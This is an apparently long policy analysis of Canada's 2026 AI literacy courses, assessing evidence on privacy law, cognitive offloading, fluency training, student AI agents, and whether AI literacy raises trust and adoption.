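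In July, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) listed the bill at second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general purpose, and showed that debate had not yet begun. Geist, in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (2026), counted privacy reform among the subjects before Parliament in October, but official records confirm the bill's progress only as far as second reading.

Passing C-36 would not protect people quickly either. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the bill will not take effect until about 2030. A student who started grade 9 in September 2026 should finish high school in June 2030.

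Privacy campaigners also object to who would enforce the rules. C-36 would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the independent Privacy Commissioner to the new Digital Safety Commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* complains that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Solomon is also promoting the literacy courses. If people are distrustful because they feel nobody independent is in charge, this arrangement could make their distrust worse, however good the rules are.

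The courses have come before the law, by several years if Geist's estimate is right, which supports the Federation's complaint about the order. But a delay that long also makes it unattractive to wait for a law before offering any courses, because teachers would go without training for most of the decade. Provinces and school boards could instead train teachers now and hold back classroom AI tools until somebody has assessed them. Travers-Hayward asks for something similar, a slower rollout that gives research and policy time to catch up.

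Some people who want tougher online safety laws also want more education. Charlotte Moore Hepburn of the Hospital for Sick Children told MPs studying C-34 that regulation should be one part of a wider effort that includes teaching young people about the online world.

### Does using AI weaken learning?

Even an AI tool with excellent privacy and no manipulative features could be bad for a student who lets it do the thinking. Researchers call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading." It can be harmless, as with a shopping list, but students may hand over the work that was supposed to teach them something.

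Teachers share the worry. The BC Teachers' Federation (2026) surveyed randomly selected members and received 4,423 responses. More than 80% were concerned that students could become too dependent on AI or that it could harm their critical thinking, and almost four in five thought it could become harder to assess what students understand. Respondents also named benefits, most often a wider supply of accessible resources and less administrative work. The Canadian Teachers' Federation quoted the 80% figure in its October statement but left out the benefits.

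In its own 2026 survey, the Federation asked more than 6,200 teachers about their biggest concerns for education. Travers-Hayward writes that teachers often raised AI's effects on learning, and quotes an English teacher whose students type "what is my favorite memory?" into ChatGPT. In a Brookings study that Travers-Hayward cites, 65% of the students surveyed saw cognitive decline as the greatest risk of AI.

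These surveys are good evidence that teachers are concerned about AI, but weak evidence that it harms students. Teachers see their students' work every day, so their impressions deserve some weight, but they cannot know how the same class would have done without AI. The Federation's point about falling reading scores has a similar weakness. The Federation says the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has associated the fall among 15-year-olds with greater reliance on "AI and digital technology". That association could reflect phones more than chatbots, or weak readers could be turning to AI because they struggle.

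Experiments can provide stronger evidence, and the Federation cites one, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a standard chatbot, some with a version that gave hints teachers had helped write, and some with only their usual materials. Students with the standard chatbot did much better during practice, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but they did not do clearly better than those who had practised without AI.

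The Federation also relies on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of people writing essays. Those using a chatbot showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and felt less ownership of their essays. This is weaker support for a policy on schools because the researchers studied 54 adults, and lower brain activity during a task might only mean that the task was easier.

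Studies that find benefits need the same scrutiny. Travers-Hayward notes that a journal retracted a 2025 paper reporting a positive effect of ChatGPT on learning, because of doubts about its validity.

The Turkish trial gives the Federation good reason to worry about chatbots that hand students finished answers. The Federation is also right to ask for long-term independent research, since one trial in mathematics cannot establish how chatbots affect learning in other subjects. The evidence does not support treating every classroom use of AI as harmful, or companies' promises of a brilliant AI tutor for every child.

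Neither side has said much about how this evidence bears on the courses. All of these experiments studied people working with AI, so they count against the initiative only where it encourages that. A lesson about how chatbots invent sources doesn't carry the same risk. Teachers should also know about the gap between the two chatbots in the Turkish trial before they choose a chatbot or decide not to use one.

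The content of the later chapters therefore matters. "Workflow integration" could mean showing teachers how to tell a tool that gives hints from one that gives answers, or helping them fit a chatbot into every lesson. The Federation has asked Amii to let teachers across Canada review the five unfinished chapters. A review would cost little and would settle the question sooner than any bill now before Parliament.

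## The case for more than an introductory course

Some people who welcome free AI training think the student course is too short. They accept that three hours can teach someone what a chatbot is and why it sometimes makes things up, but doubt that this is enough to prepare a nurse or an accountant to use one at work. They want students to practise with AI tools repeatedly in their own fields.

A week after the strategy came out, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, ran an article arguing in its headline that "students need to be fluent with AI". *Access Without Architecture* (Dharia, 2026) cites the article for the figure that only 14% of recent graduates are confident applying AI tools in their professional work. This figure measures confidence rather than skill, so some of the other 86% may be able to use AI but sensibly wary of it.

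### Literacy and fluency

Fluency here roughly means being able to use AI well and routinely in a particular field. An AI-literate accounting student knows that a chatbot can get figures wrong, while a fluent one has checked enough AI-drafted statements to know where the errors usually are and which tasks take longer to check than to do by hand.

People can learn a fact such as "chatbots invent sources" in a few minutes, but they need repetition to form a habit of checking, preferably with feedback from someone who knows the subject. Doubling the course to six hours of general material would therefore do little for fluency.

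However, those who want more than an introduction want different things. Dharia is mainly concerned with critical understanding. Someone can recognise that an answer is biased without knowing why or who is accountable for it, and Dharia thinks the strategy teaches only recognition. Dharia also points to research on Canadian institutions that use AI in decisions about student retention and program planning. A student who can find mistakes in a chatbot's essay might not know how to challenge a system that has labelled her likely to drop out.

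The student essay published by the Canadian Science Policy Centre similarly calls for students to be able to "understand, question, and govern" AI. Even a hundred hours of practice at writing prompts would not meet that goal, though it might be enough for an employer.

### What college and university leaders said

Signal49 Research's *Preparing an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026) helps explain why few institutions have got as far as fluency. Its researchers interviewed 38 senior leaders, 23 from universities, ten from colleges and five from polytechnics. Most agreed that AI literacy was essential for graduates, but they described several obstacles to teaching it.

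One problem was that institutions disagreed about what AI literacy meant in practice, including which skills it covered and how good at them a graduate should be. An Ontario vice-provost worried that some might count knowing how to use ChatGPT as AI literacy, and objected that "familiarity isn't literacy". Most of the leaders wanted a national standard for what every graduate should be able to do.

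Faculty reluctance was another obstacle. The leaders said that instructors worried about workload, privacy, unclear guidance and the future of essay assignments, and that many wanted to keep control over what they taught. *Universities Are the Bottleneck*, an editorial from the Canadian Science Policy Centre, is more critical, saying that academics too often treat AI as a threat to manage.

Signal49 heard about this reluctance from administrators, not from instructors. Some of it is probably justified. In the Turkish trial, students who practised with a standard chatbot did worse on a later exam, so a professor who keeps chatbots out of a first-year course may be protecting students' learning.

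The leaders also complained of slow decisions. Several committees might share authority over curriculum, technology and policy, so even a small change to a course could take a long time. Industry professionals on program advisory committees help colleges keep courses relevant, but some of these committees meet only once a year. An Ontario college vice-president recalled industries insisting that AI was "never going to touch us" and saying something different a year later.

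Amii helped pay for this research, partnered with Signal49 on it and hosts the briefing online. Signal49 published it on 14 May 2026, three weeks before the strategy promised the program Amii now leads. Signal49 takes sole responsibility for the findings, and the obstacles it describes are believable. But Amii had an interest in the main recommendation, which is a common national framework developed with help from AI institutes, including Amii.

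Signal49 contacted 146 people for interviews, and those who agreed were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. The interviews ended in October 2025, the month Amii named the first members of its consortium, so they do not cover what leaders think of the course.

In the briefing, "most" means more than half of the participants, and "many" means 30% to 40%, or 12 to 15 people. Most leaders asked for a common standard, while many stressed that graduates also needed AI skills specific to their disciplines, and many raised faculty resistance. The briefing therefore supports a shared introduction more strongly than it supports further training within each discipline. The other leaders didn't necessarily oppose specialised training, since in an open-ended interview they may just not have brought it up.

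Ottawa could not easily impose a national standard on the provinces. In Policy Options (2025), Ben Karroum suggested working through the Council of Ministers of Education, where the provinces already coordinate, to set baseline principles and fund faculty training. If most Canadian institutions offer the same three-hour student course, employers and instructors may come to treat it as the baseline even if no one has agreed that it should be.

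### What the program offers beyond the basics

The government and Amii can reply that they never meant the course to stand alone. The strategy also promised "sector-relevant modules", and ISED wrote that Canadians "need experience with AI tools", with post-secondary students as the priority. Consortium members also receive Amii's subject packages. Amii had announced ten of these by June, but they did not include chemistry, which it had given as an example at the launch.

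Instructors have helped write some of this material. Kelsey Shay Regnier, who chairs early childhood education at RRC Polytech in Winnipeg, began working with Amii in October 2025 on an AI curriculum for early childhood educators. An instructor in the field is much more likely than a general course designer to know when it is unwise to let a chatbot draft a note to a child's parents.

There is also a good argument for teaching everyone the basics first. Vivek Goel, president of the University of Waterloo, called better AI literacy the most important structural change universities must make, according to BetaKit's *Ontario universities’ report says schools must help students use AI properly*. Goel wanted every student and employee to know how to use AI tools and, above all, how to assess the output. Students who don't know that chatbots invent sources will get less out of an advanced exercise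 on checking sources.

The packages are optional, which weakens the reply. Leaders told Signal49 that students' exposure to AI depended mainly on individual instructors' efforts, and the packages depend on those same instructors. Dharia says the strategy has no dedicated funding for redesigning courses or training faculty, and the Ontario report Goel was discussing also warned that institutions needed more money and expertise.

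Deeper training is also expensive. Amii's AI Pathways program, which trains energy workers, has $9 million in federal money for nearly 5,000 people, or about $1,800 each. The literacy initiative has less than $13 for each student and teacher it is meant to reach.

Work placements might provide the practice that a course can't. The strategy promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people by 2031, and ISED's *Government of Canada invests in 10,000 AI-related work placements for young Canadians* (2026) followed in September. But about 2.3 million students are enrolled in higher education at any one time, so most will graduate without a placement.

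### A nursing student in both kinds of lesson

Suppose a second-year nursing student takes the general course. (This example is illustrative, and Amii's nursing package may cover different material.) In three hours he learns how a chatbot produces its answers, how to write a clearer prompt and why he should check sources. He learns not to give a public chatbot other people's private information. He also has to find out whether his program allows AI in assignments. All of this would be as useful to a history student as it is to him.

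A few months later, on a hospital placement, he is preparing study notes about pain relief for an older patient with a sore knee. He remembers the lesson on privacy, so he leaves out her name and medical history and asks a chatbot for common treatments. It suggests ibuprofen. He checks the source, and it is genuine. But the patient has chronic kidney disease, which ibuprofen can make worse. He has followed the general course carefully, but the answer would still be unsafe for her.

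A nursing instructor could build a class around this mistake. Students would get an invented patient's chart and ask a chatbot for a care plan twice, once mentioning the patient's kidney disease and once leaving it out. They would mark the differences and discuss which details a nurse must include, which tools a hospital might approve for real patient records, and who is responsible if the plan is wrong. After several such exercises with different patients and missing facts, checking the chatbot's answers against the chart should start to become routine.

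The subject-specific class also has limits. It cannot reproduce a busy night shift, when there is little time to check anything, or teach the rules of a hospital where the student has not yet worked. Exercises built around one product may go out of date faster than a general lesson on why chatbots make mistakes.

To catch the error in the first place, the student would have needed to know about kidneys and painkillers, which students learn by studying nursing. AI exercises can teach a student to apply that knowledge to a chatbot's answer, but they can't replace it. If he had let a chatbot do his pharmacology homework, he would be bad at checking its advice, however skilled he was with the software. AI fluency that includes checking answers therefore depends on the ordinary education that critics of classroom AI want to protect.

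### The promise of AI agents for students

The strategy's most ambitious response to the demand for practice is its promise that all post-secondary students will have access to "trusted AI agents". An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding documents, comparing them and drafting a summary, with less supervision than an ordinary chatbot needs. The Prime Minister said in the launch release that the agents would be for students in every field, from the arts to medicine.

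Practice requires tools, and some students can't afford good ones. An essay in *Policy Options* (2026) warned that AI would drive inequality if access to powerful learning assistants depended on a student's ability to pay. In *Skills Central to Canada's AI Opportunity* (2026), Colleges and Institutes Canada, which represents public colleges, applauded the promise as part of a "smart and scalable approach".

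ISED named no supplier, cost or date in the strategy. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer noted in *Canada's National AI Strategy* that the strategy also left out who would develop the agents and what control universities would have over them. As of 5 December 2026, there appeared to be no public announcement of a supplier or starting date.

Alex Usher, a higher education consultant, tried to work out what the promise meant in HESA's *Canada AI Strategy and Higher Education*. Several sources had told Usher that it came directly from the Prime Minister's Office. Usher guessed that Ottawa might subsidise universities to sign deals with big AI companies, presumably American ones. Usher thought paying for subject-specific bots built by faculty and staff would be "way more interesting", but doubted that the government had this in mind.

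Even at a dollar a month per student, agents for 2.3 million students would cost about $28 million a year, more than double the federal contribution to the literacy initiative.

The supplier could be Canadian. The federal government has announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI company (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Cohere's listed commitments include opportunities for students and recent graduates, but not an agent for each of them. Universities can also make their own arrangements. *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI* describes the University of Toronto's plan to use the company's agent platform, North, to help staff and students with their work and with university services.

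Google is offering post-secondary students in Canada a free year of its Gemini assistant if they claim it by 31 December, according to MobileSyrup's *Post-secondary students in Canada can get Gemini free for one year* (2026). Because those students can already get access, the federal promise matters to them more for the better terms it could set, such as stronger privacy or a service that doesn't end after a year.

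Most of the objections concern those terms. In *Post-Secondary Students respond to the Federal Government’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy* (2026), the Canadian Alliance of Student Associations (CASA) welcomed the training and the new jobs but said it would "remain cautious" about the agents without clear regulations. CASA, which together with its Quebec partner speaks for 365,000 students, also asked for safety guidelines, particularly for students under 18. Dharia asks who will decide that an agent is trusted and what will happen to students' data, especially if the agents run on platforms governed by other countries' laws. In The Ubyssey's *Here's what Canada’s AI strategy could mean for students*, Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia, like the Canadian Teachers' Federation, wants companies to make AI trustworthy first.

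The government could partly address this by requiring any student agent to earn its planned certification label, though the strategy doesn't connect the two. The label also wouldn't settle when students may use the agent. Dharia cites a review of sixteen Canadian universities that found inconsistencies between their rules on AI and their rules on academic integrity, so a student could have a federally approved agent and still not know whether using it counts as cheating.

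The design of the agents will also affect whether students become fluent or just hand over their work. In February, Ontario Tech (2026) began testing a promising design, a Learning Agent that uses only instructor-approved material and responds to students with guiding questions instead of solutions. It resembles the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial. A national version would need instructors to choose and approve material for thousands of courses, and leaders told Signal49 that workload was already one reason for faculty reluctance.

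## Does understanding AI make people trust and use it?

The government expects people who understand AI to trust it more, and people who trust it to use it more. Critics say people distrust AI because safeguards are missing, and that no course can fix this. Researchers can test both claims, starting with the survey that supplied the strategy's figures.

### The survey behind the rankings

Canada's rankings come from a joint project of the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a global accounting and consulting firm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The 1,025 Canadians matched the national population on age, gender and region. KPMG helped pay for the research, but the university team ran it independently.

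The researchers measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, share information with it and trust it in general. Some respondents answered about generative AI, and others about AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. About 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI, compared with 46% of people across all the countries, which put Canada 42nd. Because some of these answers were about AI in health care and hiring, a course that made people more comfortable with chatbots might not change the ranking much.

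The literacy figures are mostly self-reported. In Canada, 24% of people said they had any AI training, compared with 39% worldwide. About 38% said they had moderate or high knowledge of AI (52% worldwide), and 47% said they could use it effectively (60% worldwide). KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025) ranks Canada 44th overall. Canada tied for 37th on training alone with six other countries, including Australia, France and Sweden, so the lower overall rank presumably includes the self-ratings.

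The survey also tested knowledge by asking whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. About 33% of Canadians did not know that they do, slightly fewer than the 36% across all 47 countries. Three questions are a very limited test, but Canadians may know more about AI than the ranking suggests and be more modest about their knowledge.

### Why the survey cannot show that training raises trust

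Benjie Thomas, the chief executive of KPMG in Canada, argued from these results that Canadians would trust and use AI more if they knew more about it. (KPMG sells AI training and advertises it below its response to the strategy.) ISED was just as quick to base its claim about binding constraints on the survey's figures. But Gillespie and colleagues warn in their notes on method that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data.

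People with AI training were almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it. Training might have caused the difference, but people already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to take a course. Income could also explain some of the difference. About 70% of high earners had training, compared with 18% of low earners, and high earners were twice as likely to trust AI. A well-paid consultant may have an employer who pays for courses and a job that AI makes easier, while a warehouse worker may know AI mainly as a system that monitors their work. The same course would not give the warehouse worker the consultant's experience of AI.

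Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Nigeria, India and Egypt rank high on both training and trust, but they differ from Canada in many other ways, and some countries don't fit the pattern. Hungary had the lowest rate of training in the survey, 19%, but scored 4.1 out of 7 for trust, well above Canada's 3.6. In Lithuania, half the respondents had some training, twice the Canadian rate, but trust was only 3.7.

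The link between trust and use is stronger, though it is also only a correlation. People who trusted AI tended to use it more often, but they may have come to trust it because it had been useful. Finland had the lowest trust of all 47 countries, and 55% of Finns used AI at least every few months. The figure was 50% in both Canada and Hungary, despite their large difference in trust.

Recent Canadian survey results fit poorly with the government's argument that low trust and limited knowledge hold back AI use. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Canadian employees who used AI at work rose from 34% to 58%. Over the same period, Canadians' willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.6 out of 7, and their ratings of their own knowledge did not change. However, the two surveys questioned different people, and use might have grown even faster if trust had risen.

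Employees who never used AI at work were also surveyed about why. Worldwide, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work. Only 14% said they did not understand how to use the tools, and only 12% said they did not trust them. A course might show some of the 58% a use they had missed.

The same survey offers some support for critics of the strategy. Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to score how strongly each factor predicts trust once the others are taken into account. Belief in current safeguards, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, scored 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for AI literacy. Canadians rated their country's safeguards at 3.3 out of 7, and only New Zealanders rated theirs lower.

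That is a large gap, but the warning about causality applies to the 0.62 as well. Someone who generally trusts governments and companies will probably trust their AI systems too, whatever the law says. The model also measures whether people believe safeguards are adequate, not whether they are. KPMG reports that 83% of Canadians would be more willing to trust AI if it came with assurances such as human override and accountability for mistakes. This is encouraging for the critics, although people do not always predict well how a new rule would change their feelings.

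### Do people who know more want AI less?

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. Their paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, also reports four polls, in each of which more than 60% of respondents predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at better-informed customers.

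The first compared 27 countries. In countries with more AI talent, people were less positive about AI products and less likely to trust companies that use AI as much as they trust other companies. Each doubling of a country's talent score was associated with a drop of about six percentage points in positive answers. However, the score counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, so it reflects how many specialists a country has more than what an ordinary person there knows.

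The other six studies are more relevant because participants took a test of 17 or 25 questions instead of rating themselves. This table shows how much receptivity changed with each extra correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
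| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| 7 | The same group | The same preference, for more routine tasks | +0.08 |

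These effects are small to moderate. In the fourth study, someone who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. In the third study, test scores alone accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much people used AI.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more interested in it because it seems magical to them. A chatbot's love poem may fill you with awe if you have no idea how the chatbot wrote it, but may impress you less if you know that it predicts likely words from patterns in a vast amount of text. In the fourth and fifth studies, people with lower scores found AI more magical, and this statistically accounted for at least part of their greater interest.

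The seventh study tested the idea by varying the task. Some participants considered jobs such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and those who knew less about AI were keener to hand these jobs to it. Others considered jobs such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources, and those who knew more were keener. This is better news for the government than the paper's title suggests, because much of what a business might want from AI is closer to checking facts than to writing opinion columns.

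Literacy could also raise some kinds of trust without raising use, which would complicate the government's reasoning. In the fifth study, people who knew more about AI thought it was more capable and feared it less, both of which seem like trust, but they were slightly less interested in using it.

By contrast, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on whether warmth and personal detail make a chatbot more persuasive, found that participants who rated their own AI literacy highly relied more on the chatbot but trusted its competence less. The results may differ because self-ratings partly measure confidence. If so, a course that mainly made people feel more capable might increase their use of AI, while one that taught them how it works might not.

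### How far the finding holds

The title of the American Marketing Association's summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), is stronger than the evidence supports. Participants reported their actual use of AI only in the third study. In the second, students said whether they would use a chatbot to do their assignments, and those who said no might have been thinking about plagiarism rules. About 42% of those students also failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

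*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the third study and found that the result depended heavily on the kind of tool. Tully and colleagues had averaged people's use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with their use of image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For the last four, the estimated probability that someone had never used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low test scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

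Literacy may still affect chatbot use. When Inouzhe Valdes's reanalysis adjusted for the same personal characteristics as the original study, people with higher literacy scores used writing assistants significantly less often. This result was weaker and less stable than the one for other tools, but it is more relevant to the initiative, whose courses deal largely with chatbots.

Careless answering might also explain some of the original finding. For each of the four less common tools, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it, so someone who clicked answers at random would appear to use these tools more than most people do. They would also do badly on the literacy test. Random answers would therefore produce a strong effect for obscure tools and a weak one for ChatGPT, roughly as Inouzhe Valdes found. An attention check at the start of the survey would have caught only some of these participants.

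The most important limitation, which Tully and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured what people already knew and did not teach anyone about AI. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in temperament, education or work, just as people with training do in the KPMG–Melbourne survey. The researchers suggest that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal, but they call for experiments to test this. Their studies are good evidence against assuming that literacy raises use, but only weak evidence that a course would lower it.

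### What happens when researchers teach people about AI

An experiment can avoid these problems by choosing at random who gets a lesson. With enough people, those who get the lesson and those who don't should be similar in income, enthusiasm and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the lesson.

Fan, Ge and colleagues tried this with 274 American adults in December 2025 (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026). About half took an interactive tutorial that had them act as a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. They guessed the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. These tasks are simplified versions of the steps developers use to train language models. The other participants watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

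Compared with the video, the tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from about 51 to 55 out of 70. Trust fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video, with no significant difference between the groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. That seems plausible, but every group had a lesson, so people may also have given lower answers just because they were answering the question a second time.

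Each participant then talked to a chatbot that was trying to influence them. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and a third recommended "featured" hotels. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Resisting persuasion is not always good, since giving to Save the Children is a reasonable choice. But there were some signs that people had become more selective about where they gave. Among people who gave money, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average than the others did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages come from small groups, so they are only suggestive.

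This experiment counts against the claim that literacy produces trust, because a lesson that made people feel more knowledgeable did not make them more trusting than a history video did. It also suggests that a short lesson can change behaviour without separately affecting trust. It cannot show whether people would use AI more or less in the following months, which is what matters for adoption.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that literacy adjusts people's reliance on AI instead of simply increasing it. It cites one study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it. In another, which followed people in the United States, Spain and Chile, AI literacy had no direct effect on trust in AI-generated news. Teachers with a deeper understanding of AI saw more benefits and more reasons for concern.

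### Trusting AI the right amount

A course that makes people trust AI less may still have worked if they trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust. Gillespie and colleagues write that high trust and use "are not simply end goals" and recommend helping employees develop trust that suits the system and the task.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. One user accepts all of them. A second user, who has taken a good course, accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. A third has heard that AI makes mistakes but can't tell which answers are wrong, and rejects 25 at random.

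| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Trained | 70 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| Doubts at random | 60 | 15 | 5 | 65 |

The trained user trusts the system less than the first user does, but performs best. The trained user and the random doubter both accept 75 answers, but the trained user judges 20 more answers correctly. A survey that measured only how much people trust AI would not show this difference.

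The advantage may also be larger than five answers. If the answers concern drug doses, accepting 5 wrong ones instead of 20 could justify a lot of extra checking. If they are dinner suggestions, the first user probably chose sensibly and saved some time.

The right amount of trust also changes as AI improves. If the system got 95 answers right and the trained user kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge only about 87 correctly, while the user who accepted everything would judge 95 correctly. A course that teaches people to expect frequent mistakes could therefore leave them too sceptical a few years later, unless it also teaches them to keep testing the tools they use.

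People sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. In the KPMG–Melbourne survey, two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems, found that too little trust was the more common problem. Students got the answer wrong after ignoring a correct suggestion in 46 of about 315 attempts, and after following an incorrect one in 13.

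A good course might raise trust among people like those students and lower it among the careless employees. Average trust could stay the same even though both groups had improved, so a rise or fall in Canada's trust score would not show whether the courses had worked.

### What would settle the question for Canada

Because the public course is rolling out gradually, Amii could run an experiment. If more people apply than the community organisations can take at first, Amii could choose the first participants by lottery and compare them with the people still waiting.

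The experiment would not have to be large for a national program. If half of those waiting used AI regularly, Amii would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 55% among those offered the course. It should follow everyone it offers a place, including people who drop out, because those who finish are likely to be the most interested.

Amii would need to measure knowledge, trust, judgment and use. A short test could cover knowledge, and repeating the KPMG–Melbourne survey's questions on trust would allow comparisons with earlier results. To measure judgment, Amii could show participants AI answers it knew to be right or wrong and ask which they would accept. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students worked with a language model, recommends observing behaviour as well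 as asking people about themselves. To measure use, Amii could ask people six months later which tasks they had used AI for, and ideally check their answers against records they agreed to share.

The same experiment could test the critics' argument. Half of each group, chosen at random, could also learn about legal protections or the planned certification label, once these exist. If that information raised trust more than the course did, that would support the critics' view. The test would be imperfect because reading about a law is different from living for years under one that works.

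The government's argument would be strongest if people offered the course trusted and used AI more but were no more likely to accept wrong answers. If they also became more likely to accept wrong answers, the course would be increasing adoption while weakening their judgment. If their judgment improved but they trusted and used AI less, the course would have given them the agency that Amii wants for them, but ISED would need another way to increase adoption.

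The hardest result to interpret would be no change in trust or use. It could mean that understanding AI has little effect on either, or that people didn't learn enough in 90 minutes for any effect to show. The knowledge test would help distinguish between these explanations, so Amii should include it even if the government is mainly interested in adoption.

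## How much a short, free online course can teach

People can learn basic facts about AI in a few minutes, and several recent experiments suggest that a short lesson can change how they use a chatbot soon afterwards. There is much less evidence that the effect lasts, or that people learn to rely on AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. None of these experiments tested the Essentials courses, but they give a rough idea of what 90 minutes or three hours could do for someone who finishes. Figures from other countries suggest that many people who start will not finish.

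### Gains in knowledge

An Australian trial is probably the best guide to the public course, because it recruited adults without university degrees. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) showed one group a brief animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, another group images with the same messages, and a control group neither. The animation group scored 4.1 out of 5 on a knowledge test, compared with 3.7 for the images group and 3.1 for the control group. That is a large gain for a few minutes' viewing, although the researchers wrote the test themselves, presumably based on the lesson.

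School classes on AI also seem to work. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined 57 results from 16 sources and found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a typical pupil from the middle of an untaught group to above about 81% of it. A self-paced online course will probably produce a smaller gain than a class with a teacher in the room. The analysis compared results by school level, year and type of publication, so it does not show how much of the gain came from longer classes or from pupils rating themselves.

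How much a course appears to teach depends heavily on the test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees in a robotics program whose first group came from the Navy and community colleges. They improved significantly on quizzes about each unit, but their scores on two general AI literacy tests did not clearly rise. The groups were small, and the general tests may have missed some of what the program taught. Still, a high average on a quiz at the end of Amii's course would be weak evidence that students could apply the material elsewhere.

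### Gains in confidence

Many evaluations ask people to rate themselves instead of testing them. Jones reviewed 39 studies of AI literacy in higher education and found that researchers relied largely on self-ratings and that few used objective tests. Self-rating is also common in medicine. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* reviewed courses that mostly lasted less than three months. A third of the courses used before-and-after surveys, and only three studies used multiple-choice questions.

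Self-ratings tend to make courses look good. After the university course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' confidence in detecting hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make up, rose by 1.2 points, the largest gain in any of the eight areas they rated. They may well have become better at detecting hallucinations, but a confidence rating does not test whether they would spot an invented source.

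The link between people's confidence in their AI literacy and their actual knowledge appears to be very weak. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that tested people's AI literacy and asked them to rate it themselves. The average correlation was 0.055, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so self-ratings would explain about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research program and used German-speaking adults, so the figure for Canadians could be higher. A separate study of 288 teachers also found weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between different parts of a questionnaire and a test.

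Some people may even become overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated more.

People's ratings of their own AI literacy can also rise without a lesson. *Thinking Like a Scientist*, a 2025 study, compared interactive AI tutorials with static ones and with a basic control group that had no AI tutorial. Among people who used the interactive tutorial on language models, the average self-rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77. But on one of the other topics, the basic control group's rating also rose, by 0.09. People may rate themselves more generously the second time, so an evaluation needs a comparison group even if it only measures confidence.

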